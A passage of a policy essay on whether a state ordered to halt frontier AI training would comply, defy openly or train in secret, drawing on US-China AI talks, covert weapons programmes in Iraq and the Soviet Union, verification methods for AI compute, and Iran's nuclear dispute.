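The agreement had little detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to raise through the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

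Harsh language clearly didn't stop Beijing from reaching a deal with Washington within two weeks. A forecaster who had read the Global Times editorial as a sign that China would refuse to talk would have been wrong. But the episode is a poor test of whether public anger can stop a government, for several reasons:

- The attacks on the essay don't show that ordinary Chinese people were angry.
- Amodei runs a company. Beijing could condemn his essay and deal with the American government without contradicting itself.
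- President Xi gave up nothing that Amodei had asked for. Just before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026).

A dialogue is also a much smaller step than a halt. Its survival under nationalist pressure is therefore only slightly encouraging about the prospects for a halt, though its collapse would have been a very bad sign.

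### What became of the November meeting

China said the next exchange would take place in November, and the United States said by November. In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what the exchange might cover. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what would happen if one side failed to report one. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said the September talks had been too short to settle such details.

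Official language grew warmer. On 23 October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

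On 16 November the United States created a new irritant by announcing tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about another, an AI declaration that Washington had signed with nine other countries. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI but said that the two sides were still in touch about the leaders' meeting, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

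When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The article doesn't mention a session of the AI dialogue. Trump said afterwards that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but hadn't discussed what those would be, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

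Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article about what the dialogue should discuss next, still gave November as the date of the next round in a caption. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round had taken place or published a result. Officials may have met quietly. They had held the first dialogue inside trade talks, and Bessent seems to have regarded the Shenzhen summit as part of the process. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

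Competition between the US and China can explain the slow progress even without public anger. Three days after the September agreement, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. A government with those priorities could reject a halt even if its citizens were paying no attention.

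### If the United States were told to stop

The United States has more of the leading AI laboratories than China, yet discussions of nationalist backlash usually assume China would be the country told to halt. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let the United States veto an order against itself. But it could still face an order from a body without vetoes, or from a group of countries that threatened to withhold chipmaking equipment. The hardest case for an American president would be an order based on Chinese intelligence that no American was allowed to see.

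American officials were hostile even to a pause imposed by their own government. On 15 September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves, as Qi reports. Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for what they built but insisted that the United States stay ahead. Trump told reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins". A pause ordered from abroad would face the same objections, plus the complaint that foreigners had no right to order it.

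Washington has dealt with that complaint before, over the International Criminal Court. The court, in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. The United States never joined, but the court can claim jurisdiction over Americans who commit these crimes on a member state's territory. In 2002 Congress passed the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which bars most cooperation with the court and lets the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans it detains. Critics call the law the Hague Invasion Act because of that second provision. The Senate backed the measure by 75 votes to 19.

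In 2020 the first Trump administration imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor and a senior colleague over an investigation that included American conduct in Afghanistan. President Biden lifted them the next year. Trump authorised new sanctions in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By the end of that year the sanctions covered eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors.

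Public anger can't explain much of this. In a 2002 Chicago Council poll, about 70 percent of Americans said the United States should take part in the court. Opposition came mainly from the Pentagon, conservative politicians and officials who objected in principle to foreign judges trying American soldiers. An American government could therefore defy a halt even if the public wasn't pressing it to, and a forecaster watching only the polls would miss that danger.

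Secrecy didn't explain much of Washington's opposition to the International Criminal Court either. Washington objected to the court's jurisdiction over Americans and Israelis, and stronger evidence would not have answered that objection. It objected less when the accused were Russian. In 2023 Biden ordered American agencies to share evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine with the court, although Russia, like the United States and Israel, wasn't a member.

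A halt under a treaty that the United States had ratified would be harder to dismiss, and the US government does sometimes comply with rulings by outside bodies. In 2003 the World Trade Organization ruled against American tariffs on imported steel, and the European Union threatened retaliatory tariffs, including some on goods from politically important states. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs within weeks. This avoided the retaliation, and he presented the retreat as a success by saying that the tariffs had achieved their purpose.

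American treaty practice suggests how Congress would limit an AI agreement in advance. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but the law implementing it lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. With a similar exemption for an AI treaty, a president could refuse a halt without formally leaving the treaty.

A president who wanted to comply might also be unable to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans on death row, because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush directed state courts to carry out the ruling. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's directive bound the state. Unless Congress had already authorized the president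 to stop a training run, an AI company could probably challenge a halt in much the same way.

Some Americans would support the order. Executives including Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for slower development, and Altman wrote that competitive pressure should not justify recklessness. But neither had asked China to decide when American companies should stop. If American officials couldn't see the evidence, even people who wanted a slowdown would have trouble defending this one, and the White House would probably refuse before anyone could poll the public. The main exception would be if American agencies had already found the danger themselves. Washington could then stop the run on its own authority without mentioning the foreign order.

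## Estimating whether training would continue in secret

A government that trains AI in secret doesn't need its citizens' approval, because it has to hide the programme from them as well as from foreigners. This is a problem for the claim, often made by people who warn of a nationalist backlash, that an angry country would carry on training in secret.

Public anger may make secrecy less likely, because a government whose citizens would cheer it for defying the order may defy it openly. Secrecy suits a government that doesn't want to stop but can't risk being seen to refuse, perhaps because State A could cut off its chips. Evidence that open defiance is more likely should therefore often lower a forecaster's estimate that training would continue in secret.

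### How anger could help a secret programme

Anger could still make a secret training run easier to staff. The run would need engineers and data centre workers, most of whom could find other jobs. If they see the halt as a foreign attempt to cripple State B, joining the programme feels like national service, and the government can recruit people who would otherwise have refused.

The same feeling would discourage whistleblowers, and undisclosed evidence makes this worse. An engineer who has read that a model can help design a pathogen has a strong reason to report that its training is continuing, but one who has seen only the order would be risking prison over a danger nobody has described. The risk of prison is obvious to everyone in the laboratory if B's security services are already hunting for whoever gave A the original test results.

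Officials who resent foreign inspectors can help a secret programme without knowing that it exists. They can delay a visa or insist on another form without orders from the government. Governments also obstruct inspectors as a matter of policy, as Iran has done by reducing its cooperation under pressure.

Anger might also reduce the political damage of being caught. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had helped Pakistan build its nuclear bomb, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and many Pakistanis still regarded him as a hero. People in B who thought the halt was a rival's trick might be just as forgiving towards a minister who evaded it. Foreign governments would not be, though, and B's leaders would probably fear their punishment most.

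Even without public anger, B's leaders may have a motive to cheat, because they don't want to fall behind A. They know that obeying would leave them behind if only B has to stop, and if A has promised to stop too, they may suspect that it hasn't. Scher and colleagues expect every party to their treaty to want assurance that the others have no secret projects, and they make providing it one of the treaty's main aims.

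### Iraq after the Osirak raid

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Her earlier paper, *Can an Attack Deny Iran the Bomb?* (2010), dates the programme to September 1981, when it received its own staff, ample money and a clear mandate from Saddam Hussein.

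*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) describes Saddam's reasons as the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar remembered them. Saddam, who had released Jafar from prison to work on the programme, asked why Israel could have nuclear weapons and Iraq couldn't, and said Iraq would need something to deter the next attack. Jafar persuaded him not to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." International inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere.

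Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These famous figures come from Jafar and from Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, who left the country in 1994. Hamza is a questionable source. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel called him a "professional liar", and David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him, came to think he was exaggerating. Hamza also gave a different figure for the programme's initial size, telling an audience in 2000 that about 500 people had worked on it before the raid (Carnegie Endowment, 2006).

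The later figures have better support. According to exportcontrols.info, a website on nuclear export controls, the CIA told Congress in 1993, before Hamza left Iraq, that the country probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. Only a few hundred of them were probably key, according to the same site. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* lists a first estimate of about $5 billion for the programme's total value and later estimates of twice that.

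But these figures describe the programme as inspectors found it after the 1991 Gulf War, so they can't show how quickly it grew after the raid. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, writes that the programme progressed only fitfully until 1987. It clearly became very large over ten years, but the 25-fold increase in funding is much less certain because it depends on a starting figure supported by little except the two scientists' word.

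Saddam might eventually have started a secret programme even if Israel had not bombed Osirak, so the raid may only have brought the decision forward. He had been telling aides since 1978 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons, as Bennett Ramberg notes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians worked there all the time, which might have led him to look for another route.

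Iraq never finished a bomb. Reiter writes that by August 1990 it had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans for a thousand more, which Jafar expected to be ready in 1993 or 1994. Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid, takes the lack of a bomb as proof that the raid worked. Reiter replies that inspectors would probably have stopped Iraq from making plutonium at Osirak, and that Iraqi scientists hadn't solved several problems of bomb design. On either view, a government can decide to cheat and still not have succeeded after a decade, so a forecaster should estimate the chance that B starts a secret programme separately from the chance that the programme succeeds.

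Iraqi public opinion plays no part in any of these accounts. Saddam had a grievance, feared further attacks, and could imprison scientists. The raid also killed eleven people, so it was a much greater provocation than an order to halt AI training. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, report that Braut-Hegghammer considered Iraq unique and warned against using it to predict how another state would respond.

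State B's engineers, unlike Iraq's, would already know how to do what the order forbids. Similarly, according to a Belfer Center commentary, attacking a research reactor would have different effects from attacking a country that is mastering the whole process of making nuclear fuel. B might therefore need far less than ten years.

### The Soviet Union after the 1972 convention

The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention without any such provocation. The treaty, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided no inspectors. Within about two years of signing it, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

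Soviet citizens knew nothing about their country's biological weapons program, so public anger can't have driven it. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

Many people inside the programme believed the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. The Americans may have encouraged the mistake. According to the former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff, the FBI had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

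It is hard to say how much this belief mattered, since it was convenient for people whose careers depended on the work. Soviet biologists had also lobbied for the programme, which brought money to a neglected field. But the case shows that a state can actually stop and still fail to convince its rival. In the invented example, A could switch off every forbidden training run, and B's leaders might still assume A had moved them elsewhere.

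The Soviet case also gives little reason to rely on whistleblowers. The first senior insider to expose the programme to the West, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat was founded. If the programme employed an average of 10,000 people, which is probably too low, that is one such defector per 150,000 person-years. Most employees knew only their own part, and few could travel abroad. AI researchers in a more open country would find it much easier to talk.

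### Iraq after 1991

The opposite mistake is to assume that a country is hiding something because it looks guilty. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and at first Iraq cheated. The Federation of American Scientists describes how Iraq buried its uranium enrichment equipment, dug it up and drove it from site to site. Once, while inspectors waited at the front gate of a military camp, a convoy left by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

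That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons, but it kept too few records to prove this later. It also continued to hide its past biological programme until 1995. Few foreign governments believed it when it said it had nothing left.

Iraq eventually gave a fairly complete account of its nuclear program. After Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, Iraq handed inspectors more than 500,000 pages of documents. By December 1998, the International Atomic Energy Agency had no key nuclear disarmament issues outstanding, according to findings reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Yet a text from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, reports intelligence that Iraq was hiding every component of three nuclear weapons except the fissile cores, with details as specific as the type of trucks involved. Investigators found no such weapons after the 2003 invasion.

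Iraq had other reasons for behaving suspiciously. Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have dangerous weapons, and his officials accused the UN inspectors of spying, sometimes correctly. He also wanted to keep his nuclear scientists together and "available when needed", as the *Nuclear* volume of the American-led investigators' 2004 report quotes him. B's government would probably want to keep its best AI researchers together during a halt as well, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the team was idle or working in secret.

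A backlash makes obstruction weaker evidence of cheating, because it gives honest officials a reason to obstruct too. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is cheating, and that a cheating government would obstruct inspectors 80 percent of the time. If an honest government would obstruct them only 20 percent of the time, obstruction raises the estimate to 50 percent. If a backlash makes an honest government obstruct 60 percent of the time, obstruction raises the estimate only to 25 percent. These figures are invented, but a forecaster who ignored the public mood in B could make an error of about this size.

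### When cheating pays

A simple model helps to show how much a backlash could change B's decision. All of its figures are illustrative. Suppose B's leaders value a successful secret training run at 10 and would lose 20 if caught. Hiding the run costs 1 either way, and complying is worth 0. If the chance of detection is p, the expected value of cheating is:

10(1 − p) − 20p − 1 = 9 − 30p

Cheating therefore has a positive expected value if the chance of detection is below 30 percent. At 35 percent the expected value is −1.5, so B's leaders would comply.

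If a backlash makes citizens more forgiving and cuts the loss from 20 to 12, the expected value of cheating becomes 9 − 22p, and the threshold rises to about 41 percent. A 35 percent chance of detection then no longer deters B, because cheating has an expected value of 1.3.

This estimate of a backlash's effect is generous because it assumes that at least 8 of the 20 points came from blame at home. If only 4 did, and the backlash halved them, the loss would fall to 18 and the threshold would rise only to 32 percent. Domestic blame is probably a small part of the loss under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, which allows members to respond with sanctions and even sabotage.

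Other beliefs can matter as much as the public mood. The table shows the chance of detection below which cheating is worthwhile, with one assumption changed at a time.

| What B's leaders believe | Loss if caught is 20 | Loss if caught is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 30% | 41% |
| There is a 40% chance that A is still training, which would cost B 10 if it had stopped | 38% | 50% |
| There is a 10% chance that B will be punished even if it complies | 37% | 46% |
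| The training is dangerous enough to halve the value of success | 16% | 24% |

In the second row, fear of A is enough to make cheating worthwhile at a 35 percent chance of detection, even if the public is completely calm. The Soviet programme suggests that this fear can persist even after the rival has stopped.

In the third row, keeping the evidence secret is itself harmful. If A can accuse B without showing its evidence, B's leaders have more reason to expect punishment for something they haven't done, so complying protects them less. Iraq, for example, was invaded years after it had given up the weapons it was accused of having.

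The last row has the largest effect. If B's leaders come to believe the forbidden run could produce something they can't control, a 35 percent chance of detection deters them even after a backlash. The evidence A is withholding might well persuade them of this. An imposer that hides its evidence to protect a source may therefore be giving up its best chance of making B want to comply.

The model assumes that B's leaders act as one decision-maker who carefully weighs risks and benefits, which Saddam did not do. It is also of little use for predicting the behavior of a government that has no idea how likely detection is. B's leaders and the forecaster would both be guessing at that probability.

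### What inspectors could detect

Researchers have begun to work out how states could check each other's AI development, but most don't claim that states could do it today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding hidden data centres. Inspectors could start counting chips in known data centres immediately, but most of the more technical methods would need years of development.

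Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a country is using its declared chips as it says, and that it has no large undeclared collection of them. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that monitor the data passing between chips
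- sensors that record physical signs of activity, such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. But Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress on them. The other three rely on people and could start much sooner. The paper says that the effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on "the number and loyalty of accomplices", and a backlash would change that loyalty.

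Baker and colleagues give no probabilities of detection, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate where a backlash would matter. Suppose each layer has a 10 percent chance of exposing a secret run, and a backlash halves that chance for the three layers that rely on people.

| Layers in place | Chance of detection, calm public | Chance of detection after a backlash |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 47% | 37% |
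| Only the three that rely on people | 27% | 14% |

With all six layers and the model's starting figures, B complies when there is no backlash. It would still comply if the backlash only lowered the chance of detection, because that chance would be 37 percent and the threshold for compliance is 30 percent. It would also comply if the backlash only reduced the loss from being caught, because the threshold would rise to 41 percent but the chance of detection would stay at 47 percent. If the backlash did both, B would gain by cheating. With only the three layers that rely on people, B would gain by cheating even without a backlash. Until the technical layers work, the quality of verification may therefore matter more than the public mood.

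A halt would also have to cover research, since better methods can make up for fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that researchers are obeying, and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, and paying whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Both incentives might work well in a calm country, but after a backlash, B's newspapers could easily portray a researcher who took foreign money and moved abroad as a traitor.

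Another of Scher's proposals is for leaders to declare publicly that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. A president who means to comply loses little by saying so, but one who has spent weeks calling the halt a foreign plot would find it awkward. Forecasters could therefore treat silence as a mild warning sign.

Whistleblowers may become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people who could report it. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of the work by the time any such agreement takes effect. Small research projects are already hard to find. Scher cites a Peter Barnett study which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for around half of the new methods behind two well-known models. Testing whether a method works at full scale usually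 takes far more computing power, which gives inspectors a better chance of noticing it.

### Why detection gets harder over time

Training is also becoming more efficient. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so counting chips remains worthwhile.

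Scher and colleagues estimated that sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 6,400 of these chips six months. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continued, the same result would take roughly 1,100 chips after one year and 180 after two. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are meant for runs that use thousands of chips for months, so they could catch a run at the start of a halt but might miss one that achieves the same result two years later.

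Progress would probably slow during a halt. Scher informally guesses that bans on research would cut the effort going into frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. The draft by Scher and colleagues also allows the ceiling on training to be lowered as methods improve. But each reduction would forbid training that B had been free to do the year before, giving its government a new grievance to publicise.

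More efficient training also makes false accusations more likely. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders misjudge models they can use and test, an intelligence service could easily misjudge a training run it knows only from a few intercepted messages.

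## Iran's nuclear programme as a worked case

In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. No other case comes as close to an international halt on a technology the target country prized. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent and bombs use about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can produce both.

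The order rested largely on facts that Iranians could read about. An exiled opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then confirmed years of undeclared nuclear work. But the accusation that Iran had been designing a bomb came mainly from foreign intelligence, and Iran never got a full copy of the evidence.

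### The file Iran could see but not keep

In 2005 a member state told the IAEA about a collection of documents that the agency came to call the "alleged studies". As the IAEA (2011) described it, the file ran to more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings. It covered three lines of work:

- making "green salt", a uranium compound that can be processed for enrichment or turned into metal
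- testing high explosives and detonators
- redesigning the nose of the Shahab 3 missile to carry a new payload

The state that the agency didn't name was the United States. Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, reported in 2009 that Washington had supplied the green salt information. By most accounts, the core of the file came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. More than ten other countries later added material such as financial records and details of officials' travel.

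Between February and May 2008, the agency showed Iran some of the evidence. According to Iran's own account, in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, its officials received a list of the documents and saw electronic versions. The agency told them it couldn't hand over copies because the United States had not given permission. The agency had received much of the file only in electronic form, so it couldn't test the paper or ink and had to ask the Americans what forensic checks they had done.

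Iran's officials could read the accusation and dispute it, but they couldn't give the documents to their own experts. Iran was therefore in a better position than State B would be if nobody there could see any of the evidence, but in a worse one than a government that had the file.

Iran replied in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment. It confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations but dismissed the documents as forged, mostly because of their form and format. The refusal to provide copies made that objection hard to settle, since experts need to examine a document to judge whether it is genuine. Iran's envoy to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, went further the next year, writing that the United States had withheld the originals because it had only forgeries, according to International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*. Secrecy is weaker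 evidence of a pretext than he claimed, as the earlier sincerity calculation showed, but his argument was easy to understand and outsiders couldn't disprove it.

The Americans had a plausible reason for refusing. Common Dreams (2008), in an article that doubted the file was genuine, reported their concern that Iranian security officers could identify the author of some notes by the handwriting. The agency's head still thought the refusal was hindering his work. In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, ElBaradei (2008) asked the states that had supplied the documents to let him share them with Iran, and asked Iran to specify which parts were true.

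In November 2011 the agency published a detailed analysis of the accusations, with names, dates and a chart of the organisations involved, but not the documents themselves. This is a rough test of what disclosure achieves, and Iran's official position didn't change. One Iranian commentary, in Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, claimed that the CIA had given fake documents to President Obama, who passed them to the agency's new head, Yukiya Amano. Ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 made no progress.

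Iran began to cooperate in November 2013, three months after President Hassan Rouhani took office and while he was negotiating over sanctions. The evidence in the file was much the same as before, so politics caused the change.

### What the inspectors concluded

In July 2015 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a timetable for resolving the accusations. Iran submitted written explanations in August, and its experts met the agency's in September and October. The results are in the agency's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015).

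The agency concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear bomb. Some uncoordinated work continued later, including computer modelling of a bomb between 2005 and 2009. None of the work went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills, according to the passages that EA WorldView quotes. The agency had no credible indications of relevant work after 2009.

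The Americans' file appears to have been accurate on the main point. Inspectors visited two workshops described in it and found that they matched the description. Iran also confirmed much of what the agency had heard about its organisations, but denied that the organisations were part of a weapons programme.

Other parts of the case were weaker. The agency had received no new information since 2011 on the warhead's firing system or on preparations for a nuclear test. It downgraded one indicator concerning neutron sources, and it corrected the location of an explosives experiment from the Marivan region to a site called "Marivan". In 2011 it had reported that 19.8 kilograms of uranium material at a laboratory were unaccounted for, but it later decided that the discrepancy was within the normal uncertainty of its measurements. People in State B could likewise face an accusation that was broadly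 true but wrong in several details.

Iran never admitted to having had a weapons programme, but the IAEA's board closed the matter on 15 December 2015. The Iranian news agency Tasnim opened its article, *IAEA Releases Report on PMD in Iran’s Nuclear Program*, by announcing that the inspectors had no credible indications of suspicious work, and only afterwards gave their findings about the past. Both sides could accept this arrangement because Iran's obligations under the nuclear deal did not depend on a confession.

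### What Iranians told pollsters

Pollsters don't seem to have asked Iranians whether they believed the alleged studies were genuine, so the case can't show how much the secrecy affected the public. But in a Gallup poll at the end of 2012, when sanctions were close to their harshest, 63 percent of Iranians said the country should continue to develop nuclear power despite them, and 17 percent disagreed. When asked who was most responsible for the sanctions, 47 percent named the United States and 10 percent named their own government.

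Iranians gave a much less patriotic answer to a different question. In January 2018 the University of Maryland asked them what was hurting the economy most. About 63 percent chose mismanagement and corruption at home, and 32 percent chose foreign sanctions and pressure. This poll and Gallup's are five years apart, and sanctions were lighter in early 2018. Still, Iranians could easily blame Washington for the sanctions and Tehran for the state of the economy. Someone who saw only the Gallup result would have overestimated how well the sanctions protected the government from blame.

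*Who Rallies Round the Flag?* (RezaeeDaryakenari, 2024) looked for a rally effect in nearly 2 million tweets by more than 1,000 Iranian influencers during Donald Trump's first presidency. The study classified the tweets using supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. Sanctions on the whole country generally led influencers, even moderate opponents of the government, to write more favourably about it. Sanctions on particular people or organisations had a milder effect, and its size depended on the target.

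Tweets have dates, so they can show opinion moving within days of an announcement, which Frye's surveys of Russians could not. But influencers are a poor sample of any country, especially one where the government blocked Twitter. They also write for an audience, so an opposition figure may criticise sanctions to avoid looking like Washington's ally, without thinking any better of the government. The result on targeted sanctions is probably the most useful one for State B, because an order to a few AI laboratories looks more like a targeted sanction than like a trade embargo.

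### Why fifteen years is too long

*Economic Sanctions and Nationalist Solidarity* (Farzanegan and Gholipour, 2026) compares Iranian answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, in 2005 and in March and April 2020. The first survey came before the UN sanctions and the second during the American "maximum pressure" campaign.

| Share of Iranians who | 2005 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
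| Were very proud of their nationality | 62.8% | 83.5% |
| Put strong defence first among national aims | 12.6% | 35.4% |
| Had a great deal of confidence in the armed forces | 21.4% | 70.2% |
| Had a great deal of confidence in the government | 16.9% | 18.9% |
| Had a great deal of confidence in parliament | 12.5% | 19.9% |

The samples contained 2,667 and 1,499 people, so chance can't explain the large gaps. The gaps hardly shrank when Farzanegan and Gholipour adjusted for age, income, religiosity and other characteristics. After these adjustments, confidence in the armed forces was still about 47 percentage points higher in 2020.

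However, the "sanction" variable is the year of the survey. It equals 0 for everyone interviewed in 2005 and 1 for everyone in 2020, so it captures the effect of everything that happened in between. Adjusting for age or income corrects for differences in who answered, but it can't remove the effects of nationwide events. Iranian forces and their allies fought Islamic State during those years. In January 2020, about two months before the second survey, an American drone killed General Qasem Soleimani, Iran's most famous commander. If Iranians rallied around their army because of that killing, the comparison would count that as an effect of sanctions.

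Iranians may also have become more afraid to answer candidly. In November 2019 security forces killed hundreds of people protesting against a rise in fuel prices, and Iranians interviewed a few months later had good reason to be careful. The rise of only 2 points in confidence in the government doesn't rule this out. Iranians could criticise the elected government more safely than the armed forces, so caution could have inflated stated confidence in the armed forces much more.

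Some of the change wasn't specific to Iran. The average share putting defence first across all participating countries also roughly doubled, from 11 to 21.8 percent, although the countries were not the same in both rounds. In Russia, which was also under heavy sanctions by the second round, the share of very proud people stayed at 44.2 percent. Farzanegan and Gutmann (2025), in *Intensity of International Sanctions and Internal Conflict*, report that the share of Iranians willing to fight for their country rose only from 70 to 73 percent between the same two surveys. A large surge of nationalism would probably have raised that figure more.

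Farzanegan and Gholipour acknowledge that they found an association, not a definite causal effect, though they think sanctions are the most plausible explanation. Iran took part in the survey in 2000, so researchers could at least check which way opinion was moving before the sanctions. Surveys every few months would be much better, because they could show whether confidence in the army jumped when sanctions tightened or when Soleimani died.

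Iranians expressed far more trust in the army than before, but hardly any more in their politicians. So even if sanctions caused the whole change, Iranians did not rally around the government in the sense that Frye tested in Russia. A pollster in State B should ask separately about the president, the army and the AI laboratories, since the public could rally around one of them and not the others.

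### Unrest under sanctions

Galtung's "naive theory" predicts that hardship turns people against their rulers, the opposite of a rally. Farzanegan and Gutmann tested it with quarterly data from 2001 to 2020. They measured the intensity of sanctions with an index based on American and British newspaper coverage. The index peaked at 0.99 in early 2012 and fell to 0.06 in the third quarter of 2015, when Iran signed the nuclear deal. Their statistical model estimates what usually follows an unexpected jump in the index, after allowing for economic growth and oil revenue.

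After such jumps, the risk of civil disorder and terrorism rose and the risk of civil war fell. Farzanegan and Gutmann suggest that hardship drives some people to protest, while the foreign threat keeps society's main factions from fighting each other. They also think sanctions may make civil war less likely by making its probable outcome clearer to both sides.

The finding needs some caution because the outcomes are a consultancy's risk ratings, not counts of riots or attacks. The raters presumably read the same newspapers that feed the index, so a burst of alarming coverage could raise both the ratings and the index. But the general pattern fits November 2019, when Iranians protested in large numbers and the state survived.

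A training halt would do most people little harm, so such unrest would matter for State B mainly if B refused the order and A responded with sanctions. B's public might then become both angrier with A and more willing to protest against its own government.

### How Tehran came to accept limits

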